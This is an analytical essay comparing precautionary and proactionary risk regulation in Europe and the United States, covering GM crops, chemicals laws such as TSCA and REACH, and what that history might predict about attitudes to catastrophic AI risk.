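# Precautionary and Proactionary Regulation in Europe and the United States, and What They Predict About Attitudes to Catastrophic AI Risk

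## The precautionary and proactionary principles, and what a risk attitude is

The precautionary principle and the proactionary principle are rival rules for governing new technologies whose dangers nobody can yet measure. Under the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay action against a serious possible harm. In its stronger versions, developers must prove a technology safe before they release it. The philosopher Max More wrote the proactionary principle in 2004 as a reply. It puts the freedom to innovate first and requires anyone who wants to restrict a technology to account for the harm the restriction would do, including lost benefits. Commentators usually associate precaution with the European Union and the proactionary outlook with the United States.

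Europe's reputation for being more precautionary than the United States has some basis. European regulators were stricter than American ones on genetically modified crops and many industrial chemicals. In 1999 Pascal Lamy, then the EU's trade commissioner, said that Americans would allow a product if nobody had proven a risk, while Europeans would withhold authorisation if there was "a chance of risk". Wiener and Rogers (2002), in *Comparing precaution in the United States and Europe*, quote the remark as an example of the conventional wisdom, which they dispute.

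A European decision to reject a crop because it might be harmful does not reveal why the regulators rejected it. They may have thought harm likely, or unlikely but dreadful, or a statute may have left them little choice. Some of these causes would carry over to artificial intelligence and some would not. The decision is therefore not enough to predict that Europeans will be alarmed by AI, which some of its own developers have warned could end in human extinction, or that Americans will wait for proof.

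### Versions of the precautionary principle

The precautionary principle has roots in German environmental policy of the 1970s. By the early 2000s, at least fourteen international documents contained versions of it, and these versions differ a great deal.

Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) is a weak version of the precautionary principle. Where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". The governments that signed gave up an excuse for inaction but did not promise any particular action. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, calls such weak versions a truism, though a useful one. Still, in a 1998 poll nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take economically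 costly steps against global warming until its seriousness was certain.

The Science and Environmental Health Network's (SEHN's) *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) describes the January 1998 meeting in Wisconsin that produced the best-known strong version. SEHN was one of the conveners, and the 32 participants were scientists, lawyers, activists and treaty negotiators from the United States, Canada and Europe. They dropped both of Rio's qualifications, so that any threat of harm to health or the environment calls for precautionary measures, whatever the measures cost. They also said the proponent of an activity "should bear the burden of proof", because existing policy gave new products the benefit of the doubt and left victims to prove what had caused any damage, which was difficult. Some advocates want the proponent to prove that no damage will occur, while others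 want proof only that the risk is acceptable.

The EU's official version is the *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), published by the European Commission, the EU's executive. The EU treaty of the time mentioned the principle once, for environmental policy, and did not define it. The Commission extended it to human, animal and plant health and wrote guidelines for its use. Officials must first identify a possible harm and get as complete a scientific evaluation as the data allow. The principle applies only if that evaluation leaves the risk too uncertain to determine. Officials should then consider even the view of a minority of scientists, if that minority is credible. The Commission regards the choice of an acceptable level of risk as "eminently political". Officials may respond by funding research, warning the public or doing nothing, among other options.

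If officials restrict a product, the restriction must be proportionate to the protection they want, must not aim at zero risk, and must rest on a comparison of the drawbacks of acting and not acting. It is provisional and lasts as long as the data are inadequate and the risk looks too high to impose on society. Producers of medicines, pesticides and food additives already had to show safety before sale. For most other products, consumers must demonstrate the danger, according to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, the EU's official summary. The Commission allowed officials to shift the burden of proof to a producer in a particular case, but said that this "cannot be made a general rule".

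The famous strong statement of the precautionary principle came from a meeting in Wisconsin, and the European Commission declined to generalise its central clause. Sunstein, a critic of the principle, finds the Commission's text mostly sensible, but he objects to its giving health precedence over economic considerations. He argues that a tiny gain in health would not justify an enormous expense, and that such expenses damage health too. Wiener and Rogers think the text is close to President Clinton's executive order on regulation, which directed American agencies to rely on sound science and maximise net benefits.

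### Sunstein's objection, and his exception for catastrophe

Sunstein mainly criticizes the strong form of the precautionary principle, which he takes to require regulation whenever a possible risk meets a minimal threshold of scientific plausibility, even if the evidence is speculative and the economic cost is high. He objects that this rule gives no guidance, because every option, including inaction, carries some risk to health or the environment, and so the rule forbids them all. The more usual objection is that it would cost too much.

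Slow approval of medicines protects patients from badly tested drugs, but some patients die waiting for drugs that would have saved them. Ground-level ozone appears to harm health at low levels, but there is also evidence that it reduces cataracts and skin cancer, so a regulator who follows the strong rule has to both control it strictly and leave it alone. Wiener and Rogers add that a precautionary regulation is itself a human activity, so its proponents would have to prove it safe before anyone could adopt it.

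Sunstein argues that the precautionary principle seems to offer guidance because people see only some of the risks. They dislike losses more than they like equal gains, so they notice the harm a new technology might do but overlook the benefit it might have brought. Vivid hazards also distract them from less vivid ones, and many people assume that nature is benign.

Part of the defenders' reply is in the Wingspread statement, which calls for examining all the alternatives, "including no action". If developers have to show that something new is safer than the alternatives, the strong version of the principle no longer leads to paralysis. But it also loses most of its strength, because officials are again comparing options, roughly as the Commission told them to.

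A better reply is that the risks on the two sides may be of different orders, a lost convenience against an irreversible disaster. Sunstein accepts this, and in *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle — and Managing Fear* (2005) he proposes an Anti-Catastrophe Principle for catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. For these risks, regulators might do best to follow maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein further supports the idea in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), arguing that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses and that politicians put off precautions whose costs fall now and whose benefits come much later.

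Sunstein has since asked how this would apply to AI, and is warier. Sunstein (2024), *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, uses the philosopher John Rawls's three conditions for when maximin is reasonable: nobody can assign probabilities, the worst outcome is one that people can hardly accept, and they care little for what they give up by avoiding it. AI arguably meets the first two. Sunstein doubts that it meets the third, because eliminating AI's worst cases would also eliminate very large gains in money, health and safety. He also thinks regulators are rarely completely ignorant of probabilities, since they can usually put bounds on a risk, such as above 1% and below 5%. Yet when he asks how likely AI is to do horrific harm within fifty years, he lists 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% and sees no basis for choosing among them. These positions are hard to reconcile, and he introduces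 the essay as, in part, a "mildly desperate" request for help from decision theorists.

### The proactionary principle and permissionless innovation

More drafted the proactionary principle after a 2004 summit held by the Extropy Institute, an organisation devoted to improving the human condition through technology. The first draft of *The Proactionary Principle* puts the burden of proof on "those who propose restrictive measures". Under this draft, decision-makers should judge risk by the available science rather than popular perception, treat technological risks on the same basis as natural ones, and estimate what society loses by abandoning a technology. The 2005 revision has more about procedure. It calls for explicit forecasts, disinterested experts, a devil's advocate, and a trigger for revisiting the decision once conditions may have changed.

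More allows restrictions to be considered if the potential impact has "both significant probability and severity", and they must then be proportionate. On a plain reading, a catastrophic harm with low or unknown probability fails this test. More also wants known threats dealt with before hypothetical ones and immediate threats before distant ones. Other clauses would give such a harm more weight, since he prefers measures with the highest expected value and ranks irreversible impacts above temporary ones. He does not say which clauses take priority.

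Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, came to a similar view by studying internet regulation. His *Permissionless Innovation* made its title the name for a policy of allowing new technology by default and dealing with harms as they appear. *The Proper Governance Default for AI*, published in May 2022, six months before the release of ChatGPT, applied this policy to AI and treated "permissionless innovation" as another name for More's principle. Thierer's main argument is that engineers find a system's faults by running it, so a rule that stops them from running it also stops them from finding the faults. He also argues that rules written in advance will miss harms that nobody foresaw.

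Thierer makes an exception too. He would reserve the most extreme controls for harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic" or a direct threat to life. He thinks that autonomous weapons already qualify, that the vast majority of AI does not, and that critics who disagree must prove their case with a cost-benefit analysis. He and Sunstein therefore agree that some catastrophic risks deserve strict precaution, but they disagree about how much a critic must know before it is imposed. Sunstein's exception is for risks with no assignable probability, which Thierer's critics would struggle to prove.

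No federal statute adopts More's principle or Thierer's, and the United States has never adopted the precautionary principle as a general basis for regulation. In 2002 John D. Graham, then the White House's chief reviewer of regulations, compared a universal precautionary principle to a unicorn. American law still contains a good deal of precaution under other names. In the Clean Air Act, Congress told regulators to set air standards with "an adequate margin of safety". In a 1980 case about benzene in workplaces, however, the Supreme Court held that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration must show a "significant risk" before regulating. "Proactionary" is therefore a label that observers put on American practice, and whether it fits has to be checked risk by risk against what officials did.

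### Rules before the harm, remedies after it

Much of the practical difference between the two principles is timing. Before-the-fact regulation restricts a product's release through measures such as testing requirements, licensing or a ban. After-the-fact regulation responds to harm through lawsuits, fines and recalls. Thierer holds that after-the-fact remedies are generally better for innovation, and lists those that American law already offers: tort suits, class actions, contract law, recall powers and consumer protection. More's objection is that precaution works like an injunction issued without a court.

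Nearly every government uses both principles, so the useful comparison is how much they rely on each. Wiener and Rogers treat precaution as a continuous variable. A regulation is more precautionary the earlier it takes effect and the more tightly it restricts the suspected source of harm. Relative precaution is how early and how strictly one government regulates a given risk compared with another.

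A government that waits may allow something harmful (a false negative), and one that acts early may block something harmless (a false positive). One old argument for acting early is that false negatives kill people while false positives only cost money. Wiener and Rogers reject this argument because people also die when a government blocks a medicine or a safer substitute.

### A worked example

Suppose a technology yields a benefit of 100, in whatever unit one likes, and carries a probability *p* of a catastrophe that costs 10,000. Nobody knows *p*. The best that anyone can do is to place it between 0.1% and 5%. The expected net value of allowing the technology is

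100 − 10,000 × *p*

which is +90 at 0.1%, zero at 1% and −400 at 5%. A ban yields zero throughout. The rules described above come out as follows.

| Rule | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weak precaution (Rio) | Open | Uncertainty about *p* is no excuse for inaction, but no particular action follows |
| Strong precaution (Wingspread) | Forbid | The developer cannot show that *p* is below 1%, let alone zero |
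| The Commission's guidelines | Provisional limits possible | Officials weigh both sides, call for research into *p* and review the result |
| Maximin | Forbid | Allowing could end at −9,900; a ban cannot end below zero |
| Proactionary principle | Allow | Critics cannot show that *p* is above 1% |

On a generous reading, the strong precautionary rule and the proactionary rule use the same threshold here. Both would allow the technology if research narrowed the range to between 0.1% and 0.5%, and forbid it if the range narrowed to between 2% and 5%. They disagree only while the range includes 1%, when the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. Breakeven analysis, Sunstein's tool for bounded uncertainty, has the same limit. It settles a case only if the whole range lies on one side of the breakeven point.

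Using the midpoint of the range does not help much either, because the choice of midpoint reverses the answer. The ordinary average of 0.1% and 5% is 2.55%, which gives a net value of −155 and a ban. The geometric mean (about seven times the bottom of the range and one-seventh of the top) is 0.7%, which gives roughly +29 and a permit. Someone with no idea where in the range *p* lies could defend either midpoint. Sunstein calls it arbitrary to treat every possibility as equally likely.

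The same numbers can illustrate his objection to the strong rule. Suppose the ban carries its own probability *q* of a different catastrophe of the same size, which the technology would have prevented. The net value of allowing the technology rather than banning it becomes 100 − 10,000 × (*p* − *q*), and the breakeven point moves from 1% to 1% plus *q*. A strong precautionary rule forbids the technology because of *p*, but the same rule applied to the ban forbids the ban because of *q*.

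After-the-fact remedies work less well in this example than they do for a faulty toaster. Suppose the developer keeps the whole benefit of 100 and has assets of 500. A court cannot collect more than 500, so at *p* = 5% the developer's expected liability is 25, and going ahead is profitable even though the expected result for society is a loss of 400. The prospect of a lawsuit deters well only if the defendant could pay for the harm. Trial and error is also slow to reveal *p*. If the true probability is 1% per trial, the first trial goes well 99% of the time, so a good result provides very little evidence about *p*.

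### Belief, weight and rules

The example separates three parts of what people loosely call a risk attitude. For a polity (a self-governing political unit such as the EU, one of its member states or an American state), these are a belief about how likely a harm is, the weight people give the harm against the benefits, and the rules the government adopts.

Suppose a polity multiplies the catastrophic loss by a weight *w* before comparing it with the benefit, so that it allows the technology only if 100 is more than 10,000 × *w* × *p*. Two polities may both believe that *p* is 0.5%. One uses a weight of 1, gets +50 and allows the technology. The other uses a weight of 3, gets −50 and bans it. A third polity believes that *p* is 1.5% and uses a weight of 1, so it also gets −50 and bans the technology. We therefore cannot tell from a polity's rule alone how likely it thinks the catastrophe is.

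A weight above 1 need not be a mistake. Sunstein notes that most people would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1% chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble costs slightly less on average, and that they buy insurance for a similar reason. The other habits of mind he describes affect different parts of the attitude. Vivid examples mostly raise people's estimates of probability, and the dislike of losses raises the weight.

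Rules are by far the easiest of the three parts to observe, and the reputations of Europe and America rest mainly on them. But a ban shows at most that *w* × *p* exceeded some threshold. It often shows less, because a statute may already have put the burden of proof on the developer, so even officials with modest fears will refuse approval.

Beliefs are about particular hazards, so what French or American voters thought about the danger of modified maize is no guide to what they think about the danger of an AI system. Weights might be a lasting trait of a political culture, and rules might persist through agencies, statutes and drafting habits that outlast the original dispute. A prediction about AI from the regulatory record requires weights or rules to be stable from one technology to the next, which is a strong assumption, particularly for weights.

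### Catastrophic AI risk

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced AI causes mass death or comparable irreversible damage. This could happen through misuse, such as someone using a capable model to make a biological weapon, or through loss of control, where AI systems act against their operators' intentions and the operators cannot reliably correct them or shut them down. Most of what people mean by harm from AI is more ordinary, such as biased hiring software, invasions of privacy and bad medical advice. A government can regulate these harms strictly while having no rule about catastrophe, or the reverse. The EU's AI Act uses a broader term, "systemic risk", for large-scale harm that the most capable general-purpose models could cause, including catastrophe.

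## The view that Europe became the more cautious regulator: GM crops and chemicals

David Vogel, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, dates European caution to about 1990, though commentators often treat it as older. His book *The Politics of Precaution* (2012) is the standard statement of the view that Europe and the United States regulate risk differently. He holds that American rules on health, safety and the environment were usually stricter for the thirty years before 1990. Since then the EU has become stricter than the United States on hormones in beef and milk, antibiotics in animal feed, genetically modified (GM) crops, greenhouse gases and the testing of chemicals.

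### American precaution before 1990

*The Politics of Risk Regulation in Europe and the United States* (Vogel, 2003) gives evidence from the less familiar earlier period, when American rules were often stricter. In the late 1950s Congress barred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from allowing any food additive that caused cancer in animals. No European country had such a rule. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned the insecticide DDT in the early 1970s, when Britain, France and Germany only restricted it. American law required environmental impact assessments from 1969, and European law from 1985. Congress refused to pay for a supersonic airliner in 1971, partly because environmental groups warned of damage to the upper atmosphere, while Britain and France kept funding theirs.

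Medicines show the same pattern. After the FDA came close to approving thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, Congress tightened the approval rules in 1962. Companies introduced nearly four times as many new medicines in Britain as in the United States during the 1960s. American government auditors later found that 13 of the 14 significant new drugs they tracked had reached patients in Europe years before patients in the United States.

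The early case most like a catastrophic risk is the depletion of the ozone layer, a global, uncertain and possibly irreversible danger on which the United States acted before the European Community. In the mid-1970s scientists suspected that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, were destroying it, but were unsure how fast or even whether CFCs were the main cause. Congress decided in 1977 that a "reasonable expectation" of harm was enough to justify restrictions, and the EPA prohibited CFCs in most aerosols. In Europe only Norway and Sweden, which made no CFCs, did the same. The European Community at first refused to act, then in 1980 agreed to a 30% cut from 1976 levels. The British environmental expert Nigel Haigh thought officials had picked 30% because industry could manage it without much trouble.

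Vogel does not claim that the United States was stricter on everything. He cites a 1985 study of four countries that found similar records on suspected carcinogens, though the United States was usually the first to take significant action. The political climate he describes was nearly the reverse of today's stereotype. Americans trusted officials less than Europeans did and were more sceptical about the benefits of new technology. American campaigners could fight business in public and in court, while in Europe experienced civil servants settled most questions quietly with the companies concerned.

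### Vogel's three causes

Vogel explains the change by public pressure, the preferences of political leaders, and the criteria officials use to judge risks. From around 1990, European voters demanded more protection and American voters demanded less, so alarms about new hazards gained public support more easily in Europe. Risk regulation became a partisan matter in the United States, and Republican victories made new statutes much harder to pass, while the European Commission, Parliament and Council (where the member governments vote) were all more willing to add protections. American courts and procedures also came to require agencies to have more scientific proof before controlling a product, while the precautionary principle allowed European officials to act with less.

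I don't expect these causes to carry over to AI equally well. Public pressure usually concerns a particular hazard, and elections can replace leaders. Criteria for judging risk are more general, since a court that requires firm proof that a solvent is harmful will probably require the same for software. A prediction about AI based on Vogel's history therefore depends mostly on those criteria.

Vogel's critics think he picked unrepresentative cases. The International Risk Governance Council agrees with them in *Transatlantic Patterns of Risk Regulation* (2017), citing research on a random sample of risks that found only a slight shift towards European precaution. The shift is easiest to see in GM crops and chemicals, so these cases test how much the view can explain at its best.

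### GM crops: two starting points

In 1986 the White House published its Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology. The framework rested on the view that moving a gene with laboratory tools created no special kind of danger, so it applied the existing laws on food, pesticides and plant pests to the finished product. The United States has never passed a general GM crop statute.

A company with a new GM maize deals with up to three US agencies. The Department of Agriculture considers whether the plant could become a pest. The EPA regulates the plant if it makes its own insecticide. The FDA oversees food safety. Since 1992 it has relied on voluntary consultation, because it presumes that food from a new variety is as safe as food from the old one unless its composition differs significantly. American farmers began planting GM maize and soya on a large scale in 1996, and GM varieties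 now cover more than 90% of the US land planted with each crop.

European legislators regulated plants based on how they were made. A 1990 directive required approval for any plant made by genetic modification, whatever its traits, but breeders who mutated a plant's DNA with radiation did not need this approval. A company seeking approval submitted a risk assessment to one national authority, and the other member states could object. If an objection remained unresolved, governments voted on the application, and the Commission decided if the governments could not reach a decision.

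The same GM maize, with the same test results, could therefore be reviewed quite differently in the United States and Europe. American officials asked whether there was something wrong with it, while European officials asked the company to make a case for it, and other governments then had a say in the decision.

### Mad cow disease and the halt in approvals

The first large shipments of American GM soya reached Europe in late 1996, a few months after the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people. Vets had identified the disease, a fatal brain condition in cattle, in 1986. A committee of scientists advised the government in 1989 that the risk to humans was remote, and ministers told the public that beef was safe. The agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a hamburger in front of the cameras in 1990. In March 1996 the government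 announced that infected beef was the most likely cause of a new brain disease in young people, which has killed 178 people in Britain.

Although GM crops are unrelated to mad cow disease, the same kind of officials gave the same reassurance about both, that scientists had found no evidence of harm. A simple calculation shows why this no longer worked. Suppose a shopper begins with a 10% suspicion that a new food is dangerous. If she thinks officials would spot a real danger nine times in ten and never raise a false alarm, an all-clear lowers her suspicion to about 1%. If she thinks they would spot it only three times in ten, the same all-clear lowers it to about 7%. The difference comes from her confidence in officials, since the evidence about the food and her aversion to harm are the same in both cases.

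On this account, the scandal changed how likely Europeans thought harm was. It does not show that they weighed a given harm more heavily than Americans did, and it is a poor basis for saying that they always will. Americans would presumably have reacted similarly to a similar betrayal.

European governments responded to the alarm. The Commission approved a GM maize in the winter of 1996–97 against the wishes of most member states, and several governments then banned it at home. The EU stopped approving new GM crops after October 1998, though it never formally banned them. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block further approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the supply chain. The EU adopted those rules in 2003, along with a central assessment by the new European Food Safety Authority, and approvals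 resumed in May 2004.

The United States, Canada and Argentina had meanwhile complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 2006 a WTO panel ruled against the EU, finding that it had caused "undue delay" and that six governments had imposed national bans without adequate risk assessments. The panel did not decide whether GM food was safe or whether the EU was entitled to require approval in advance, and the EU kept its approval system.

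Since 2015 a member state has been able to ban the cultivation of a GM crop that the EU has approved. The government may cite land use, farm policy or social and economic effects, but it may not contradict the food safety authority's findings on health and the environment. Seventeen member states opted out within the year. Farmers in the EU, mainly in Spain, still grow one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize. The legal grounds for these bans do not include uncertain danger, though the bans are often cited as examples of precaution. They may reflect public distaste, or a wish to protect small farms or local seed producers, so they are weak evidence of how Europeans think about risk.

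### The 2026 law on gene-edited plants

Newer gene-editing tools can make small, targeted changes to a plant's own DNA, of a kind that could have arisen by ordinary breeding. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that plants made this way fell under the GM rules, and in 2023 the European Commission proposed to relax those rules. The new law passed on 17 June 2026 and entered into force a month later, but it will not apply until 17 July 2028, so gene-edited plants still need full GM approval in the EU until then.

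The law divides the plants into two categories, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026). Category 1 covers plants with a limited number and type of changes that could have come from conventional breeding. Once officials have verified this, the plants are exempt from the GM rules, though seed bags must carry a label and organic farmers may not use them. Plants that tolerate herbicides or make a known insecticide are excluded from category 1, however small the change. All plants outside category 1 are in category 2, where developers still need a risk assessment and an authorisation, and member states may still ban cultivation.

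For category 1, the EU has moved much closer to the American approach of 1986. AgNavigator's *EU embraces 'product-based' gene editing rules* (2026) compares the new model to those of the United States and Brazil, and reports that campaign groups call it deregulation by the back door. The legal scholars Alexandra Molitorisová and Aleksandra Hubar-Kołodziejczyk call the reform the most radical change to EU GM rules in three decades in Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026). They also report that very few European consumers now say they fear GM food, which is unsurprising because they rarely encounter it.

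This loosening is consistent with the view that Europe has a precautionary tradition. Precautionary measures are supposed to be provisional, and officials loosened the rules after decades of assessments had turned up no new hazards. In 1992 the European consumers' federation told the Commission that some products could move to faster procedures once there was experience with assessing them, and those procedures came 34 years later. The rules seem to have lasted longer than most of the fear that produced them, which is probably the best evidence in the GM case that a regulatory regime can persist without much public alarm. The case is also evidence that such a regime can give way when leaders worry about falling behind, as they did here.

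### Chemicals: who has to produce the evidence

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) was ahead of European law when Congress passed it in 1976. It gave the EPA authority over both new and existing chemicals, while the European Community's 1979 directive set up procedures only for new ones. But the evidence the EPA had to produce before using that authority was an obstacle.

About 62,000 chemicals already on the market could stay there without testing. To order a test, the EPA generally had to show that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, which is difficult without test results. To restrict a chemical, it had to prove that the risk was unreasonable and then choose the least burdensome remedy. The manufacturer of a new chemical had to notify the EPA 90 days before production but did not have to run safety tests. In 2005 Congress's auditors reported that only about 15% of these notices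 included health or safety test data. They also found that the EPA had required testing for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 existing chemicals and had restricted five.

Asbestos was one of the five, and in 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA ordered companies to phase out nearly all products containing it. Manufacturers sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban, although no one seriously disputed that asbestos causes fatal cancers. The judges said that the EPA should have evaluated less burdensome options, including their costs, before choosing a ban, and that it had not properly considered whether the substitutes were dangerous. They also thought some of the bans were absurdly expensive for the number of lives they would save, which they noted was smaller than the number of Americans who would die from swallowing toothpicks.

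The EPA did not ban another existing chemical under that part of the statute until Congress rewrote it. Ten years of work had not been enough to support a ban on a proven carcinogen, so there was little hope of banning a suspected one. In 1999 the EU banned nearly all uses of asbestos, to take effect by 2005.

The EU had its own backlog. Some 100,000 substances on sale before September 1981 had escaped testing, and national authorities were getting through them very slowly. The regulation known as REACH, which the EU adopted in 2006, dealt with this by moving the work to the companies. REACH stands for registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals, which is roughly the order in which it operates:

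- A company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must register it, with data on its properties and uses. The data requirements grow with the tonnage. A company that has not registered may not sell.
- The European Chemicals Agency checks that every registration is complete and examines a share of them more closely to see whether the data meet the legal requirements. Member states can investigate substances that worry them.
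- Officials can list a substance as one of "very high concern", for example because it causes cancer or builds up in the body. If they then move it to the authorisation list, companies must stop using it after a set date unless the Commission grants an exception.
- Officials can also restrict or ban a substance for everyone, if they show that the risk is unacceptable.

REACH only partly reversed the burden of proof, although commentators often describe it as a reversal. It reversed the burden of producing information, and for substances on the authorisation list it put the burden of justification on the user. But registering a substance requires a file, not a finding that the substance is safe, and the authorities still have to make the case for an ordinary restriction.

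| | United States (TSCA) | European Union (REACH) |
|---|---|---|
| Substances covered | About 86,000 on the official inventory, roughly half in active use | About 23,000 registered |
| Safety data before sale | No fixed set of tests for new chemicals | Required from one tonne a year, more at higher volumes |
| Who must show danger | The EPA | The authorities for restrictions; users must justify themselves for listed substances |
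| Substances restricted | Five in the first forty years, then a small number under the amended law | More than 70 restriction entries, some covering whole groups, plus 59 substances on the authorisation list |

The two inventories cover different sets of chemicals, as the American one includes chemicals that nobody makes any more and the European one leaves out anything below a tonne. Even so, the difference in restrictions is large.

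Congress amended TSCA in 2016 with bipartisan support. The EPA no longer has to find the least burdensome remedy, must ignore cost when judging whether a risk is unreasonable, and must make an explicit finding on the risk of each new chemical before it goes on sale. This moved American law some way towards the European position. In 2024 the EPA banned chrysotile, the last kind of asbestos that American companies still imported, 33 years after the court ruling. IRGC adds that the two systems differ less than they appear to, because the threat of lawsuits makes American companies careful and regulators on both sides still lack data and struggle with the cost of testing.

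### Where the two chemical regimes stand in 2026

In the United States, the pressure is towards looser regulation. In August 2026 the Senate rejected a Democratic bill that would have prevented a further delay to the EPA's reporting rule for PFAS, the long-lasting "forever chemicals". Susan Collins of Maine was the only Republican to support it (Borst, *Senate blocks move to scrap new PFAS reporting deadline*, 2026). The same month, more than 30 scientists and health advocates urged senators not to weaken TSCA (SEJ, *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk*, 2026). The near party-line vote on PFAS is what one would expect from Vogel's account of American leaders.

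Europe has stopped tightening REACH, its basic chemicals law. The Commission promised a revision in 2020, and environmental groups hoped it would make the law stricter. The Commission's review board rejected a draft in September 2025, and on 27 April 2026 the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, said there would be no proposal, according to National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026). According to AFP's *EU drops plans to revise chemical rules*, her reasons were that the industry already suffers from high energy costs and Asian competition and did not need more uncertainty.

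EU officials still use their powers to restrict chemicals. By July 2026 the EU had adopted 11 new restrictions under REACH since 2022, with six more in the final stages, according to EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap* (2026). In November the European Chemicals Agency backed a far-reaching restriction on PFAS, as dpa-AFX's *EU-Behörde schlägt neue Regeln für Ewigkeitschemikalien vor* (2026) reported. The proposal covers thousands of substances as a group, so officials would not have to prove the danger of each one. The gap with the United States in chemicals regulation remains and may be growing, although European leaders now talk about industrial costs much as American ones do.

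### Older legal traditions

If Vogel is right that the Americans were stricter in 1975 and the Europeans in 2005, neither attitude looks like a deep-rooted tradition. Both Vogel and his main critic, Jonathan Wiener, conclude that old legal traditions do not explain the pattern.

Noga Morag-Levine, a law professor at Michigan State University, disagrees with both in The Regulatory Review's *The History of Precaution*. She thinks they measure the wrong thing, because they look at how early and how strictly governments regulate, while most transatlantic disputes have been about whether a government is allowed to regulate when the science is uncertain. The precautionary principle can require officials to act, or it can protect them when they choose to act. At the WTO and in the European courts, the EU has used it mainly to defend regulations it chose to adopt.

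She traces this difference to the nineteenth century, when British and American lawyers argued over two models of public health regulation. The "nuisance" model, which comes from the common law, gave judges the final say on whether an intervention was reasonable. The "police" model, which comes from continental Europe, gave the state a general authority to protect public health and safety without first having to satisfy a judge about the evidence. On this reading, the asbestos ruling followed the nuisance model, since judges decided whether the EPA had justified its action. American law could be very strict in the 1970s and still leave the final say with judges.

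Morag-Levine's account explains why the United States went to the WTO over the lack of scientific justification and why the EU defended its right to decide, but it fits other cases less well. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), an American appeals court upheld limits on lead in petrol without proof that the lead had already harmed anyone, because the statute allowed the EPA to act on a danger. American judges can evidently be as deferential as continental ones. Britain is also hard to explain, because it is a common-law country where public opposition to GM food was among the fiercest in Europe. However, England relaxed its rules on gene-edited plants in 2023, three years after Britain left the EU, so the nuisance tradition may have persisted there throughout.

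Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology at Harvard, studies how people come to believe technical claims. *Designs on Nature* (2005) compares biotechnology policy in the United States, Britain and Germany, and uses the term "civic epistemology" for a society's settled ways of testing the knowledge it uses for public decisions. In her account, Americans expect experts to disagree and to challenge each other in hearings and courtrooms, and they tend to trust numbers that hold up under challenge. The British put more trust in experienced people with a record of public service. Germans trust expert bodies in which the relevant interests are all represented and reach an agreed position.

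Jasanoff's account helps explain the mad cow crisis. If the public trusts the person, a minister with a hamburger is a reasonable way to reassure people, but when he turns out to be wrong, the damage spreads to everything else that people like him have vouched for. When an American agency publishes a bad number, the damage is limited to that number. Jasanoff's account also makes it hard to generalize about European attitudes, because two of her three styles are European and they are quite different from each other.

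Leonelli's *Transatlantic Divergencies in the Regulation of Uncertain Risks* (2022) builds on Jasanoff's work to contrast two legal ideals. Under an evidence-based approach, which she thinks broadly describes the United States, regulators want positive proof of a hazard and of a pathway by which it could cause harm. They set aside anything less as "theoretical uncertainty". Under a socially acceptable risk approach, which broadly describes the EU, regulators may aim for a higher level of protection, act on incomplete evidence and consider factors other than science. She argues that neither approach is neutral. Demanding conclusive proof is also a value judgement, because it favours the most cost-effective protection.

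### How a tradition could persist

This history matters to AI only if the habits regulators formed while regulating GM crops and chemicals last long enough, and are general enough, to apply to a technology they had never considered. There are some plausible ways this could happen.

The precautionary principle has been in the EU treaties since Maastricht in 1992. Removing it would require every member state to agree to the change and ratify it, so it is effectively permanent. The EU has also ratified several international agreements that the United States has not, including the Cartagena Protocol on GM organisms and the Stockholm Convention on persistent pollutants. Vogel points out that governments tend to ratify treaties that fit what they already do at home. The treaties therefore resulted from the difference between EU and US regulation, but they also help to sustain it.

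Courts extend old rules to new things without a vote by legislators. In 2018 the European Court of Justice applied a 2001 law to gene-editing tools that did not exist when the law was written, and the ruling took eight years to undo. American courts have been moving in the other direction. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes, which makes it harder still for an agency to apply an old law to a new danger.

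Agencies matter too. The European Chemicals Agency and the European Food Safety Authority employ people to find gaps in the files that companies submit. A company that has paid for its files has less reason to want the system abolished, since its competitors could then enter the market without that expense. Officials also learn what kind of proof to look for, so someone who has spent a career in a registration system will start by asking a developer for the data, while someone used to preparing for litigation will start by asking whether the agency could defend its case in court.

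The main objection to this argument comes from Vogel's own history. In the 1970s the United States had nearly all of the institutions described above, including strict statutes, vigorous new agencies and fairly deferential courts, yet it lost its lead within about fifteen years. Most of the old rules survived, and the Clean Air Act still requires a margin of safety, but Congress stopped passing new statutes for new hazards. If institutions preserve existing rules but do little to produce new ones, they are a better guide to how governments will treat pesticides in 2030 than to how they will treat AI, which is a new hazard.

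### What this view predicts for AI

A reader of Vogel in 2012 would probably have predicted that Europe and the United States would respond differently if companies were about to release a technology with large benefits and some unmeasurable chance of catastrophe. European law would make developers prove safety before release, while American law would allow release until somebody could show harm. The reader would also have expected European publics and officials to weigh the catastrophe more heavily, and the gap to last through changes of government on both sides.

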